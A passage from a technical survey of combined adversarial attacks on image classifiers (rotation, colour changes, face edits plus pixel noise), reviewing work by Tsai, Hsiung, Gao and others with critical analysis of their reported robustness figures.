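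The assumption can easily fail. Suppose the network labels a picture correctly only if a score stays above zero. Rotating the picture by 25 degrees lowers the score to 1.0, and noise can then lower it by another 0.8. Rotating it by 10 degrees lowers the score only to 1.2, but the network is more sensitive to noise at that angle, and noise can lower the score by another 1.5. The two-stage search picks 25 degrees because that rotation alone lowers the score more, ends with a score of 0.2 and records a correct label. It misses the error at 10 degrees, where noise would have lowered the score to −0.3.

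Every composed accuracy in these tables is therefore an upper bound on the true accuracy, even if the noise attack is perfect. The grid is also coarse, with 12 angles and 5 offsets in each direction, or 300 versions of each image. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles, and their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks scored below 10% under shifts, while the one tested here scored 25.9%. The networks differ, so the grid may account for only part of the gap.

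Zhang and Wang searched for the warp and the noise together, repeatedly taking a gradient step on the warp with the current noise in place, then a step on the noise with the new warp in place. They trained one network on examples from this joint search and another on examples from a two-stage search that treated the warp and the noise as separate attacks. Under the joint attack on CIFAR-10, the network trained on the joint search was 53.1% accurate and the one trained on the two-stage search was 31.8% accurate. Weak examples from a two-stage search may therefore be another reason composition training did poorly for Rowe and colleagues.

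Those two numbers warrant some caution because the winning network was trained against the same kind of search used to test it. Its robustness also looks overstated because the joint attack ran for only 20 steps. Against noise alone, the network scored 64.0% after 20 steps of PGD but 52.7% after 100.

The method also doesn't carry over directly to rotations. Zhang and Wang found that gradient steps search warps well, and a warp has two parameters per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image. Gradient steps get stuck when searching over a rotation with a translation, which has only three parameters. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' conjecture that the number of parameters determines whether a gradient search works. For rotations, the dependable option is still to run the noise attack at every grid point, as Engstrom and colleagues did, which here would mean 300 noise attacks per image instead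 of one.

Such a search could only lower the composed scores, and it might lower some more than others. TRADES-All and the composition-trained network were trained on pairs from a two-stage search, so they may be better prepared for the pairs in this test than for the worst ones. TRADES-All's 20-point lead over union training on CIFAR-10 could therefore shrink.

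## Five image changes plus noise, in the most harmful order: Hsiung and colleagues, 2022 to 2023

The attackers described so far could rotate, shift or slightly warp an image before adding noise. Photographs can also be too dark, faded or tinted, often several at once. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2022) let the attacker change an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate it, add l_∞ noise, and choose the order of these six operations. They call this a composite adversarial attack. Most of the figures below come from the 2023 revision, which lists Hsiung as first author.

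### Six operations and their limits

In the table, x is the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, h is a pixel's hue (an angle on the colour wheel, from 0 to 2π), and s is its saturation, from 0 (grey) to 1 (full colour). "Clip" replaces any result outside the stated limits with the nearest limit.

| Operation | Formula | Allowed range of δ |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | clip(h + δ) to [0, 2π] | −π to π |
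| Saturation | clip(s × δ) to [0, 1] | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | clip(x + δ) to [0, 1] | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | clip(x × δ) to [0, 1] | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turn by δ about the centre | −10° to 10° |
| l_∞ noise | x + δ, separately for each pixel value | 8/255 (CIFAR-10) or 4/255 (ImageNet) |

Each of the first five operations applies one setting to the whole image, and its range includes a setting that leaves the image unchanged. The rotation range is a third of the one Engstrom and colleagues allowed, and the operations do not include translation.

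The hue range covers the whole colour wheel, so it is doubtful that the correct label always stays the same. ImageNet has separate classes for oranges and lemons, and a hue shift of about 30 degrees gives one fruit the colour of the other. Hue also does the most damage of the five changes when used alone. It lowers the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, a common network design, from 76.1% to 50.9% on ImageNet, while each of the other four leaves accuracy at 68% or more. People might make some of the same errors on hue-shifted images.

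*MultiRobustBench* (2023) makes the opposite criticism, that whole-image changes are too weak. Other attacks recolour or displace each pixel separately and can do more harm, so the paper says it is unclear how well scores from this attack reflect robustness to multiple attacks. This criticism carries less weight if the tester is interested in camera effects. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), a web demonstration and leaderboard for the attack, compares the brightness change to adjusting a camera's aperture and the hue and saturation changes to putting a filter on the lens, both of which affect the whole picture.

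### Tuning one operation at a time

The attack works through the operations in sequence. For operation k, it picks a random starting value of δ_k in the allowed range [a_k, b_k] and then repeats

$$\delta_k\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[a_k,b_k]}\Big(\delta_k+\alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta_k}L\big(f(A_k(x;\delta_k)),y\big)\Big),$$

where A_k(x; δ_k) is the image after the operation and α_k is the step size. This is the PGD update with one setting in place of thousands of pixel values, so the gradient only determines whether the setting goes up or down. With ten steps, the rule for α_k gives steps of 2.5 degrees for rotation, 0.05 for brightness and 45 degrees for hue. After the last step the attack fixes the setting and passes the altered image to the next operation. Tsai and colleagues call the method component-wise PGD.

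In testing, the attack stops as soon as the classifier makes an error. Without this rule, its success rate falls by about 2 points, so later steps sometimes undo an error that earlier steps caused.

Fixing each setting before tuning the next can miss the worst combination, as in the two-stage search of Rowe and colleagues. Tuning all the settings together should avoid this, but it was less effective in practice. Against a ResNet-50 trained on l_∞ noise, tuning all six operations together fooled the network on 72.0% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, compared with 95.8% for tuning one operation at a time.

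For any given order, both methods can choose from the same settings, so the lower figure reflects a poor search. The results for an ordinary ResNet-50 confirm this. Noise alone fools that network on every image, but the simultaneous search, which could use the same noise and five other changes, fooled it on only 80.7% of images when the order was random.

Tsai and colleagues also found that their attack succeeded more often than a grid search over the five image changes, with much less computation. Trying every combination of ten values per change would take 100,000 images, whereas five random starts with ten gradient steps per change take 250 steps. This is consistent with what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotation and translation, because a grid over five settings is either very coarse or very slow.

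### Searching for the worst order

Six operations can come in 720 orders. Gradient steps can't search these directly, since no order lies halfway between "noise first" and "contrast first". The attack gets around this by giving each operation a weight at each step. Here is an invented example with three operations:

| | Hue | Contrast | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Step 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
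| Step 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Every row and column adds up to 1. In a real order, each row and column would contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The program improves the weights as follows:

1. It makes three versions of the image, one with each operation, and blends them using the weights in the first row: 50% of the version with altered hue, 30% of the one with altered contrast and 20% of the noisy one. It treats the blend in the same way using the second row, then the third. The result is a surrogate image, which changes smoothly as the weights change.
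2. It calculates how the classifier's loss on the surrogate image depends on each weight, and increases the weights that raise the loss.
3. The rows and columns no longer add up to 1, so it divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats until all the sums are close to 1. This is Sinkhorn normalisation.
4. It picks the operation with the largest weight at each step. In the example, steps 1 and 2 would both pick hue. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to assign workers to jobs, resolves such clashes by finding the valid order with the highest total weight. Here that is hue, noise, contrast, with a total of 1.35.

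The attack then runs component-wise PGD in the new order. It updates the order at most five times.

The surrogate image is only approximate, because a blend of a rotated picture and an upright one looks like a double exposure, which no real order produces. It still helps find harmful orders. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10 with all six operations, learned orders gave lower accuracy than random ones for every model (p < 0.001).

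The learned order's advantage over a single fixed order comes partly from having more attempts. In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) timed the attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using the five image changes without noise. A fixed order took 51 seconds and left accuracy at 43.3%, while the learned order took 381 seconds and left it at 20.6%.

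### Noise that later operations amplify

The order of even simple image changes affects the result. If a pixel has a value of 0.5, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.3 for contrast gives 0.91. Changing the contrast first gives 0.85.

With noise, the order also affects the budget. If c is the contrast factor, then

$$c\,(x+\delta)=c\,x+c\,\delta .$$

Applying a contrast factor of 1.3 after adding noise of 8/255 increases the noise to 10.4/255, except where pixels reach pure black or white. A factor of 0.7 would reduce it to 5.6/255. Raising the saturation can also amplify noise that differs between the colour channels.

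The final image will usually be outside the noise ball around the original photograph, because the brightness change alone can move every pixel by 51/255. The composed test defined in the first section instead measures the noise limit from the shifted image. The result always meets that limit if the noise comes last, but a contrast increase applied after the noise can amplify it to as much as 30% above the stated budget.

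This complicates comparisons with ordinary l_∞ results. The noise-trained ResNet-50 has 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and 3.7% under all six operations. The five image changes cause some of this drop, but noise above 8/255 may also contribute. A tester can separate the two effects by always adding noise last, or by clipping the final image to within 8/255 of the same image without noise.

An experiment on ImageNet suggests that the extra noise was not the main cause of the damage. Tsai and colleagues paired noise with one image change at a time and tried both orders. These are the attack's success rates against a noise-trained ResNet-50:

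| Image change | Change, then noise | Noise, then change |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

Adding noise last was more harmful in every case, even with contrast changes, which can strengthen noise added before them. This is probably because the attack tunes one operation at a time, so noise added first is fitted to an image that the attack then alters. A better search might make more use of the strengthened noise, so it is still worth preventing contrast changes from strengthening it.

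### Results on CIFAR-10

The defence in the same paper is generalized adversarial training (GAT), which trains a network on images from the composite attack. Training from scratch was unstable, so Tsai and colleagues started from networks already trained on l_∞ noise. They also turned off early stopping during training so that every image went through all six operations. GAT-f puts the operations in random order, and GAT-fs uses learned orders.

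The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50. The column for the five changes uses learned orders.

| Training | Clean | Noise alone (AutoAttack) | Five changes | All six, random order | All six, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l_∞ noise | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| GAT-f | 82.3% | 38.7% | 66.0% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| GAT-fs | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |

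Training on noise cut accuracy under the five changes from 44.2% to 21.3%, and on ImageNet from 20.6% to 9.0%. The single-change results suggest that brightness and contrast were mainly responsible. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network scored 93.7% at the worst contrast setting, while the noise-trained one scored 79.9%. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy that Ford and colleagues found when contrast was lowered.

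GAT-fs did about three times as well as the noise-trained network under the five changes, and six times as well under the five changes plus noise in learned order. Its accuracy was 5 points lower on clean images and 7 points lower under AutoAttack. GAT-fs also had an advantage because it was trained on the same operations and ranges that the test used, while the noise-trained network was not trained on adversarial changes to hue or contrast.

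Tsai and colleagues tested a larger noise-trained network, WideResNet-34, which had 8.1% accuracy under the five changes. Continuing its adversarial training on images with random versions of those changes raised accuracy to 47.5%, compared with 66.7% for GAT-fs. When noise was added as a sixth operation, the three accuracies were 1.5%, 9.8% and 21.9%. Training on random changes therefore accounted for about two thirds of the GAT-fs gain on the five changes, but less than half once noise was included.

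Learning the order during training helped less. On ResNet-50, GAT-fs scored 3 points higher than GAT-f under the full attack in learned order, and its training took 28 hours instead of 16 hours on eight GPUs.

Different starting points may explain why these results differ from those of Rowe and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network did poorly when it trained only on combinations of shifts and noise. GAT also trains only on combinations, but its networks can already handle noise at the start. This head start should help if Rowe and colleagues' network struggled because its examples were too hard. That explanation would also fit the instability of GAT when networks train from scratch.

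The separate scores for GAT-fs also give a minimum for the union-composition gap, treating the five changes together as the shift. The network's accuracy on clean images is 82.1%, which falls by 35.5 points under 20 steps of PGD noise and by 15.5 points under the five changes. Even if these losses involved entirely different images, 31.1% of images would survive both attacks applied separately. Only 21.8% survived all six operations together, so the gap is at least 9 points. Using the AutoAttack score for noise lowers the minimum to about 5 points. Both figures assume that the search over the five changes missed few errors, and some of the gap may come from amplified noise.

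The same calculation gives no information about the noise-trained network. The accuracy losses from the two attacks applied separately add up to about 99 points, more than the network's clean accuracy. Some images must therefore fail under both attacks, and the separate attacks might account for every failure.

All the composite scores are upper bounds, partly because the composite attack searches for noise with ten steps of PGD rather than AutoAttack to save time. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, GAT-fs scored 54.1% under 20 steps of PGD noise but only 38.2% under AutoAttack. Its SVHN score of 28.2% under all six operations is therefore probably too high.

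### One change at a time on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Tsai and colleagues added the operations to the attack one by one. The three ResNet-50 networks had clean accuracies of 76.1%, 62.4% and 60.0%.

| Operations available | Ordinary | l_∞ noise | GAT-f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| + saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| + rotation | 33.4% | 21.9% | 44.5% |
| + brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
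| + contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| + l_∞ noise | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

After hue, each further image change lowers GAT-f's accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. Adding noise then lowers it by 27 points, from 38.9% to 11.8%, so the model misclassifies about seven of every eight images. GAT looks like a fairly complete defence against these image changes only when they are tested without noise.

The 27-point drop doesn't measure how strongly noise and image changes interact, because GAT-f is already weak against noise alone, scoring 25.2% under PGD and 20.9% under AutoAttack. If noise had come first in the series, the five image changes together would have lowered the score by only about 13 more points, from 25.2% to 11.8%. The separate losses are also large enough to explain the joint result even if no image failed only under the combination. Because the size of each drop depends on the operations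 before it, testers should also report the score for each operation alone.

### Ten models and a weak correlation

A network's rank under noise alone is a weak guide to its rank under the composite attack. Tsai and colleagues compared the two rankings for the top ten CIFAR-10 models then on RobustBench. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.36 between AutoAttack and the full composite attack in random order, and 0.38 in learned order. They conclude that testing only l_p noise "could be biased and incomplete". Hsiung and colleagues report a correlation of 0.16 between AutoAttack and the five changes without noise.

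Ten models are too few to establish that the correlation is weak. For n models whose positions in the two rankings differ by d₁, d₂ and so on, the coefficient is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

With ten models, the denominator is 990, and a correlation of 0.38 means the squared differences add up to 102. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the two rankings could be unrelated or could largely agree.

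The choice of models also lowers the correlation. The ten were the best under AutoAttack, so they don't cover the wide range from weak to strong defences. Ordinary networks score zero on both tests, so including some would have made the rankings agree more. The leading noise-trained models also all score so low under the full attack that small differences can reorder them. The CARBEN leaderboard lists one with 56.85% under AutoAttack and 6.56% under the full attack, and another with 66.10% and 4.88%. Repeated runs of the attack on similar networks typically varied by a few tenths of a point, so the reversal, a gap of 1.68 points under the full attack, may be real, but it matters little in practice when both models fail on more than 93% of images.

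Those low scores support the paper's conclusion much better than the correlation does. A model that withstands noise on two thirds of images but the full attack on only one in twenty has a weakness that AutoAttack doesn't measure. The leading models now on RobustBench date from 2024, so they were not among the ten. A repeat of the comparison should include them along with weaker models.

### Rotation and repeated operations

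The composite attack uses gradient steps to search for a rotation, a method Engstrom and colleagues had found unreliable because the loss has many separate peaks. Its narrower range of 10 degrees in either direction leaves fewer peaks where the search can get stuck, but it still can. Testers have little reason to use gradients for rotation alone, because they could check every half degree with 41 images.

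Sun and colleagues found a partial remedy: letting an operation occur more than once in the sequence. They divide the operation's range among the repeats to keep the total within the original limits, so two rotations are each limited to 5 degrees either way instead of 10. Each repeat starts from a new random value, which gives the gradient search another chance to escape a low local maximum.

A defended CIFAR-10 network tested on rotation alone, with one gradient step per rotation, had an accuracy of 61.6% with one rotation, 61.0% with two and 60.3% with three. The differences are small, and the extra starts may not be the only cause, because every rotation blends neighbouring pixels and so rotating three times also blurs the picture more.

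The effect was much larger when several operations could repeat. Sun and colleagues searched for sequences with an evolutionary algorithm, which recombines and alters a population of 20 sequences over 20 rounds, favouring those that cause more errors with smaller changes to the image. A second search then tries replacing one operation at a time. For CIFAR-10 they chose rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation and brightness. On the ordinary network mentioned earlier, this sequence reduced accuracy from 43.3% to 30.1% when both attacks used a fixed order, and from 20.6% to 13.7% when both learned the order.

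Repetition mattered more than order in one of their ImageNet comparisons. The most harmful sequence they found using each of the five changes once left a noise-trained network with 46.5% accuracy, while the most harmful sequence of eight operations, some of them repeated, left it with 30.8%. With a simple random search, the figures were 50.8% and 38.6%.

The longer sequences also succeeded more often against networks trained with GAT, by 5 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 15 to 20 on ImageNet. This suggests that the original attack overstates GAT's robustness to image changes, but Sun and colleagues weakened that attack by allowing it two gradient steps per operation, whereas Tsai and colleagues had used ten. Sun and colleagues also left out noise, so their results don't show how far a better sequence would lower GAT's 21.8% under all six operations.

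Mao's *Composite Adversarial Attacks* describes an unrelated method with almost the same name. It uses a genetic search to choose existing attack algorithms from a pool of 32 and chain them, so that each starts from the previous one's output. The method is meant to find a stronger attack for a given kind of perturbation, so a high success rate doesn't mean that a classifier is weak against mixtures of colour changes, rotation and noise.

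More recent work has moved away from fixed formulas. The face recognition defence *StyleAT*, for example, uses edits to a face's appearance. It also adds noise during training, because some attacks meant to change only visible features also seem to introduce imperceptible noise. JPEG compression helps expose this noise, since it mainly affects fine pixel detail and leaves the visible edit in place. The problem hardly arises with the five image changes used here, because five numbers per image leave almost no room to encode a pattern of pixel noise. Any drop in accuracy under those changes alone comes from the visible change, apart from some blurring when the picture rotates.

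## A changed smile plus noise: the semantic-preserving attack of Gao and colleagues, 2023

Unlike the attribute shifts described so far, a smile has no formula with settings such as an angle or a brightness level. It moves the lips, cheeks and eyes differently on different faces, so a tester who wants to vary it needs a program that has learned from photographs what smiling looks like. In *Robust Deep Learning Models against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used such a program to change how much a person smiles, then added l_∞ noise to the edited face. Their semantic-preserving adversarial (SPA) attack tunes the edit and the noise together. They also ran it with geometric changes such as rotation and scaling in place of the smile.

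### How a program edits a smile

Many face editors use an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and the decoder turns the numbers back into a picture. In an ordinary autoencoder, the smile and the other features of the face affect many of the same numbers, so it is hard to change the smile without changing the rest of the face.

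Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection*, devised the method that Gao and colleagues used for smiles. They trained their editor on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, such as "smiling" and "male". The method learns a matrix M with one row per attribute. For a latent vector c, training pushes the product Mc towards the face's labels, so the smile row should give about 1 for a smiling face and about −1 for an unsmiling one. Training also makes the rows of M nearly perpendicular to each other and close to length 1. To give the face new attribute values y′, the program computes

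$$c' = c - M^{\top}(Mc - y').$$

Suppose the latent vector has just two numbers, c = (1, 0.5), and the smile row is (0.6, 0.8). Then Mc = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the person is smiling. Setting the smile to −1 means subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives c′ = (−0.2, −1.1). The vector's component along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is −0.5 both before and after the edit. That direction should hold everything about the face other than the smile. The decoder then draws the new face from c′.

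### Attacking and training with attributes alone

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, had already used face editors to fool a classifier without adding noise. The classifier labeled faces as male or female. They passed each photograph through an editor and then through the classifier, and used the classifier's gradient to adjust the attribute values. The classifier was 99.7% accurate on ordinary CelebA photographs. The table gives its accuracy on 500 of them after attacks with two earlier editors, Fader Networks and AttGAN.

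| Editor | Attributes the attacker could change | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader | Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

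With Fader Networks, the gradient search did far better than random tries, even with one attribute to adjust. Engstrom and colleagues had found the reverse for rotation, and had suggested that gradients fail when there are few settings to search. These results don't fit that explanation well. The difference may arise because the published algorithm doesn't clip the attribute values to a fixed range, which would let the gradient search push them further than the random tries did. With AttGAN and five attributes, random tries found many more errors than the gradient search did, so the gradient search was not reliable here either.

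Joshi and colleagues also compared their edits with pixel noise of the same l_∞ size, 1.74, and the edits reduced accuracy more than PGD did. Even if pixel values run from −1 to 1, noise of that size can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, and nearly into any other photograph. PGD left 26.2% accuracy at this budget, while a better noise attack left 0%. The comparison mostly shows that an edited face can lie far outside any ordinary noise ball.

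An attacker who controls only a few attributes is still limited. Joshi and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error rate of a linear classifier in a simplified setting, and this limit depends on the number of attributes instead of the number of pixels. Gao and colleagues likewise argue that attribute changes alone do limited harm, especially when few attributes are available, so they add noise.

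They also drew on a training method from *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (2021), by Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, which trains a classifier for a few rounds, then repeatedly adds edited images to the training set. The search for these images lowers the classification loss, although the paper presents the method as training on the worst case. The search rewards edits that move an image's attributes and internal features far from the original while the classifier still gives the right label. The new images are therefore unusual, but not necessarily the ones most likely to fool the classifier.

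The method worked fairly well on natural shifts. In one test, a network classified the colour of a single computer-drawn object after training on only some combinations of material and position. Accuracy on the unseen combinations rose from 59.9% to 69.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best competing method. On MNIST digits with random rotation, translation and scaling, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 41.4%. Translation seems to account for most of that gain, since accuracy on digits with rotation alone hardly changed.

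Gokhale and colleagues also write that their training beats pixel-level methods against small l_p noise, but their experiments include no l_p attack. Gao and colleagues tested a network trained this way against PGD noise. On MNIST it was 12.4% accurate, compared with 9.8% for an ordinary network. On CelebA the gain was larger, from 10.4% to 35.8%, but the network still misclassified most faces.

### The SPA attack step by step

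The attack adjusts two things, the attribute value α and a "diversity variable" z, which selects among different noise patterns for the same picture:

1. It starts from initial values of α and z.
2. The editor changes the picture to match α.
3. A noise generator, which is itself a neural network, proposes a change to every pixel. Its inputs are the edited picture, the correct label, the gradient of the classifier's loss, the noise so far and z. The program adds the proposal and clips the result to within ε of the edited picture. It repeats this several times, with a step size of ε/4.
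4. The program calculates how the classifier's loss depends on α and z, working back through the classifier, the generator and the editor, and moves both in the direction that raises the loss.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, it makes one last picture with the final values.

The attacker can choose any attribute value in the range and use the full noise budget, so this is a composed test with a worst-case shift. For rotation and scaling, the editor is a spatial transformer, a network component that applies the exact geometric formula and lets gradients pass through. It first estimates the image's current angle or size and undoes it, then applies the new one.

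The attack has two weaknesses as a search method. It can use only the noise patterns that its generator has learned to make, whereas PGD can change each pixel independently. It also returns the image from the last round, even if an earlier round produced a more harmful one. Tsai and colleagues had found that later steps of their composite attack sometimes undid errors caused by earlier steps.

In SPA training, the classifier learns from each original picture, a version with a random edit and noise, and a version from the full attack. The noise generator trains alongside the classifier and is rewarded for raising the loss and for producing different noise when z differs. Like the TRADES-All method of Rowe and colleagues, SPA training mixes easier examples with hard ones.

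### Results on clothing pictures

All the networks were ResNet-20, a small standard design, and the noise budgets were about a third of the usual ones. For CelebA and SICAPv2 (microscope images of prostate tissue), ε was 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute in the main test | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ten digits | Scaling, 0.7 to 1.3 times | 0.1 |
| FashionMNIST | Ten kinds of clothing | Rotation, up to 45° either way | 0.1 |
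| CelebA | Male or female | Smile | 0.01 |
| SICAPv2 | Cancerous or not | Rotation, up to 45° either way | 0.01 |

Gao and colleagues used FashionMNIST to measure the effect of each part of the attack. In the table, "attribute edits" means Gokhale and colleagues' training method, and CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based search for noise.

| Trained on | Clean | Rotation | Noise | Both |
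|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.4% | 74.5% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| Attribute edits | 91.5% | 85.4% | 13.0% | 1.9% |
| CW noise | 92.4% | 75.4% | 51.9% | 50.9% |
| SPA | 92.5% | 88.5% | 84.3% | 80.0% |

The ordinary network is little use for judging whether rotation and noise interact, because noise alone removes almost all its accuracy. The SPA-trained network, which is more informative, loses 4.0 points to rotation, 8.2 to noise and about 12.5 to both. The combined loss is very close to the sum of the separate losses, but that doesn't rule out an interaction.

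The noise in this table comes from a learned generator. PGD noise alone lowers the SPA-trained network's score to 80.5%, only half a percentage point higher than under the joint attack.

Tuning α and z strengthened the attack on this network slightly. Under the joint attack, accuracy was 83.3% with a random rotation and a random z, 82.1% with only the rotation tuned, and 80.0% with both tuned. Against the network trained on CW noise, tuning both lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

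### More attributes on tissue images

On SICAPv2, Gao and colleagues attacked a network they had trained on PGD noise. They let the attack change up to three attributes and compared tuned values with random ones, adding noise in both cases.

| Attributes | Tuned values | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| Reshaping | 30.3% | 41.4% |
| Scaling | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Rotation | 37.3% | 38.3% |
| Reshaping and scaling | 29.4% | 35.4% |
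| Reshaping and rotation | 26.3% | 38.4% |
| Scaling and rotation | 35.8% | 37.3% |
| All three | 22.1% | 33.2% |

Tuned values lowered accuracy more in every row, and each added attribute lowered it further. But PGD noise alone reduces this network's accuracy to 33.5%. Three of the seven tuned attacks left accuracy higher than that, including the one with scaling alone, which left it 24 points higher.

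This comparison may also contain a copying error. Five of its figures match, to four digits, figures in the paper's main results for other networks or attacks, which is hard to explain by chance. For example, the score for all three attributes, 22.07%, is also the score under rotation and noise of a network trained on CW noise.

### Where noise alone beats the joint attack

The main results have the same problem. A joint attacker can leave the attribute unchanged and so has every option a noise-only attacker has, which means a good joint attack should never leave higher accuracy than a noise-only one. But SPA left higher accuracy than the best noise-only attack in 9 of the 28 combinations of dataset and training method. PGD was the better attack in the four cases with the largest gaps. In the table, L2LDA is an earlier attack with a learned noise generator much like SPA's, and the paper's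 "Min" column gives each network's lowest score.

| Dataset | Trained on | PGD noise alone | SPA | "Min" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW noise | 41.3% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| FashionMNIST | CW noise | 36.4% | 50.9% | 50.8% |
| FashionMNIST | L2LDA noise | 72.8% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| SICAPv2 | PGD noise | 33.5% | 37.3% | 30.3% |

In the first row, the network classifies at least 23% of the digits correctly under SPA but incorrectly under PGD noise alone. The noise generator is a more likely cause than blur from resizing. L2LDA noise alone leaves this network 79.3% accurate, so learned noise works poorly against it, and adding a change of size closes only part of the gap with PGD. Resizing blurs a digit slightly even when its size stays the same, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

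The "Min" column excludes PGD, so it lists 62.8% for a network that scores 41.3% under PGD. Including PGD would lower the minimum in four of the 28 cases, among them the first three above. It would also make SPA training look better by comparison, since the SPA-trained MNIST network scores 87.9% under PGD and its minimum would stay at 85.7%.

The correction also makes that 85.7% harder to trust. An attack that missed so many errors on one network may have missed some on another, especially one trained against the same kind of noise generator. Gao and colleagues list PGD noise on randomly edited images among their planned attacks, but their results table doesn't include it. Running PGD at about a dozen sizes of each digit would be a much better test.

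Other attacks give mixed support. On CelebA, the SPA-trained network keeps 89.7% accuracy under PGD and 91.3% under CW. A network trained on PGD noise and random smiles keeps 88.1% under PGD but only 64.6% under CW, so SPA training seems to have given real protection against CW, which it did not use. But on SICAPv2, the SPA-trained network's accuracy falls from 85.3% under PGD to 62.1% under CW. No single attack was reliable across these networks, and the comparison included neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack.

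The small budgets also make the results look better. When Gao and colleagues raised ε on CelebA from 0.01 to 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the SPA-trained network's accuracy under the joint attack fell from 89.1% to 45.3%, about the same as guessing between two labels.

### How much the smile adds

For each CelebA network, the table compares the best noise-only attack with the best attack that also changed the smile.

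| Trained on | Smile alone | Noise alone | Smile and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.3% | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| Attribute edits | 94.2% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| CW noise | 91.5% | 49.7% | 50.8% |
| PGD noise | 90.7% | 55.4% | 50.4% |
| L2LDA noise | 90.9% | 67.4% | 61.9% |
| PGD noise and random smiles | 92.7% | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| SPA | 94.1% | 89.7% | 89.1% |

Changing the smile lowers accuracy by at most 5.5 points more than noise alone does, and by 0.6 points for the SPA-trained network. A better joint search might find a larger effect. The faces were also only 32 pixels wide, too small to show a smile in much detail. Still, these results are weak evidence that changing the smile makes a face much easier to attack with noise.

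### What else changes in an edited face

Even that small effect may not come from the changed smile. An autoencoder never rebuilds a photograph perfectly, so the edited face differs from the original even if the smile stays the same. The noise budget covers only the noise added afterwards, and the error in the rebuilt picture could easily exceed 0.01. Gao and colleagues used a spatial transformer for their main ablation partly because it changes the picture precisely and adds no accidental noise. For faces, they could have rebuilt each photograph without changing the smile and then attacked it with noise, but they report no such control.

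The editor can also change attributes other than the intended one. Li and colleagues tested their editor for this by changing one attribute and measuring the effect on a related one. Changing the smile shifted a classifier's score for "mouth open" by 0.01, compared with 0.20 for Fader Networks and 0.07 for AttGAN. The researchers also asked 50 people to judge faces with different combinations of smile and open mouth. The judges called 68.3% of the results perfect and 26.8% unrecognisable or unchanged, which was better than either older editor.

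The CelebA test depends on a different side effect, whether changing the smile makes a face look more male or more female. Li and colleagues measured how beards and make-up affect apparent gender, but report no figure for smiles. In examples they reproduce from some older editors, adding glasses also made a face look older and more masculine. If an edit makes a woman look like a man, the test counts the answer "male" as an error, even though it may describe the picture correctly.

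This could also have affected Joshi and colleagues' results. Accuracy fell by 31 points when they let AttGAN change eyebrows as well, and Li and colleagues found bushy eyebrows hard to separate from being male in CelebA. Gokhale and colleagues show a clearer case. When they rewarded unusual edits too strongly, AttGAN drew several objects of different colours in one picture, although the classifier's task was to name the colour.

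The opposite mistake is also possible. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) uses a diffusion model to make small changes that do alter an image's true class. Robust classifiers did very poorly on these images because they had been trained to ignore small changes. A tester who assumed that small edits never change the label would have counted those wrong answers as right.

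People therefore need to look at the edited images. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes edits to faces that were meant to change a smile classifier's output. On close inspection, two of the faces it discusses had stopped smiling and one was still smiling. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes a way to organise such checks for adversarial images with no l_p limit, and reports 50 annotations for each of three diffusion-based attacks.

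### Diffusion models since 2025

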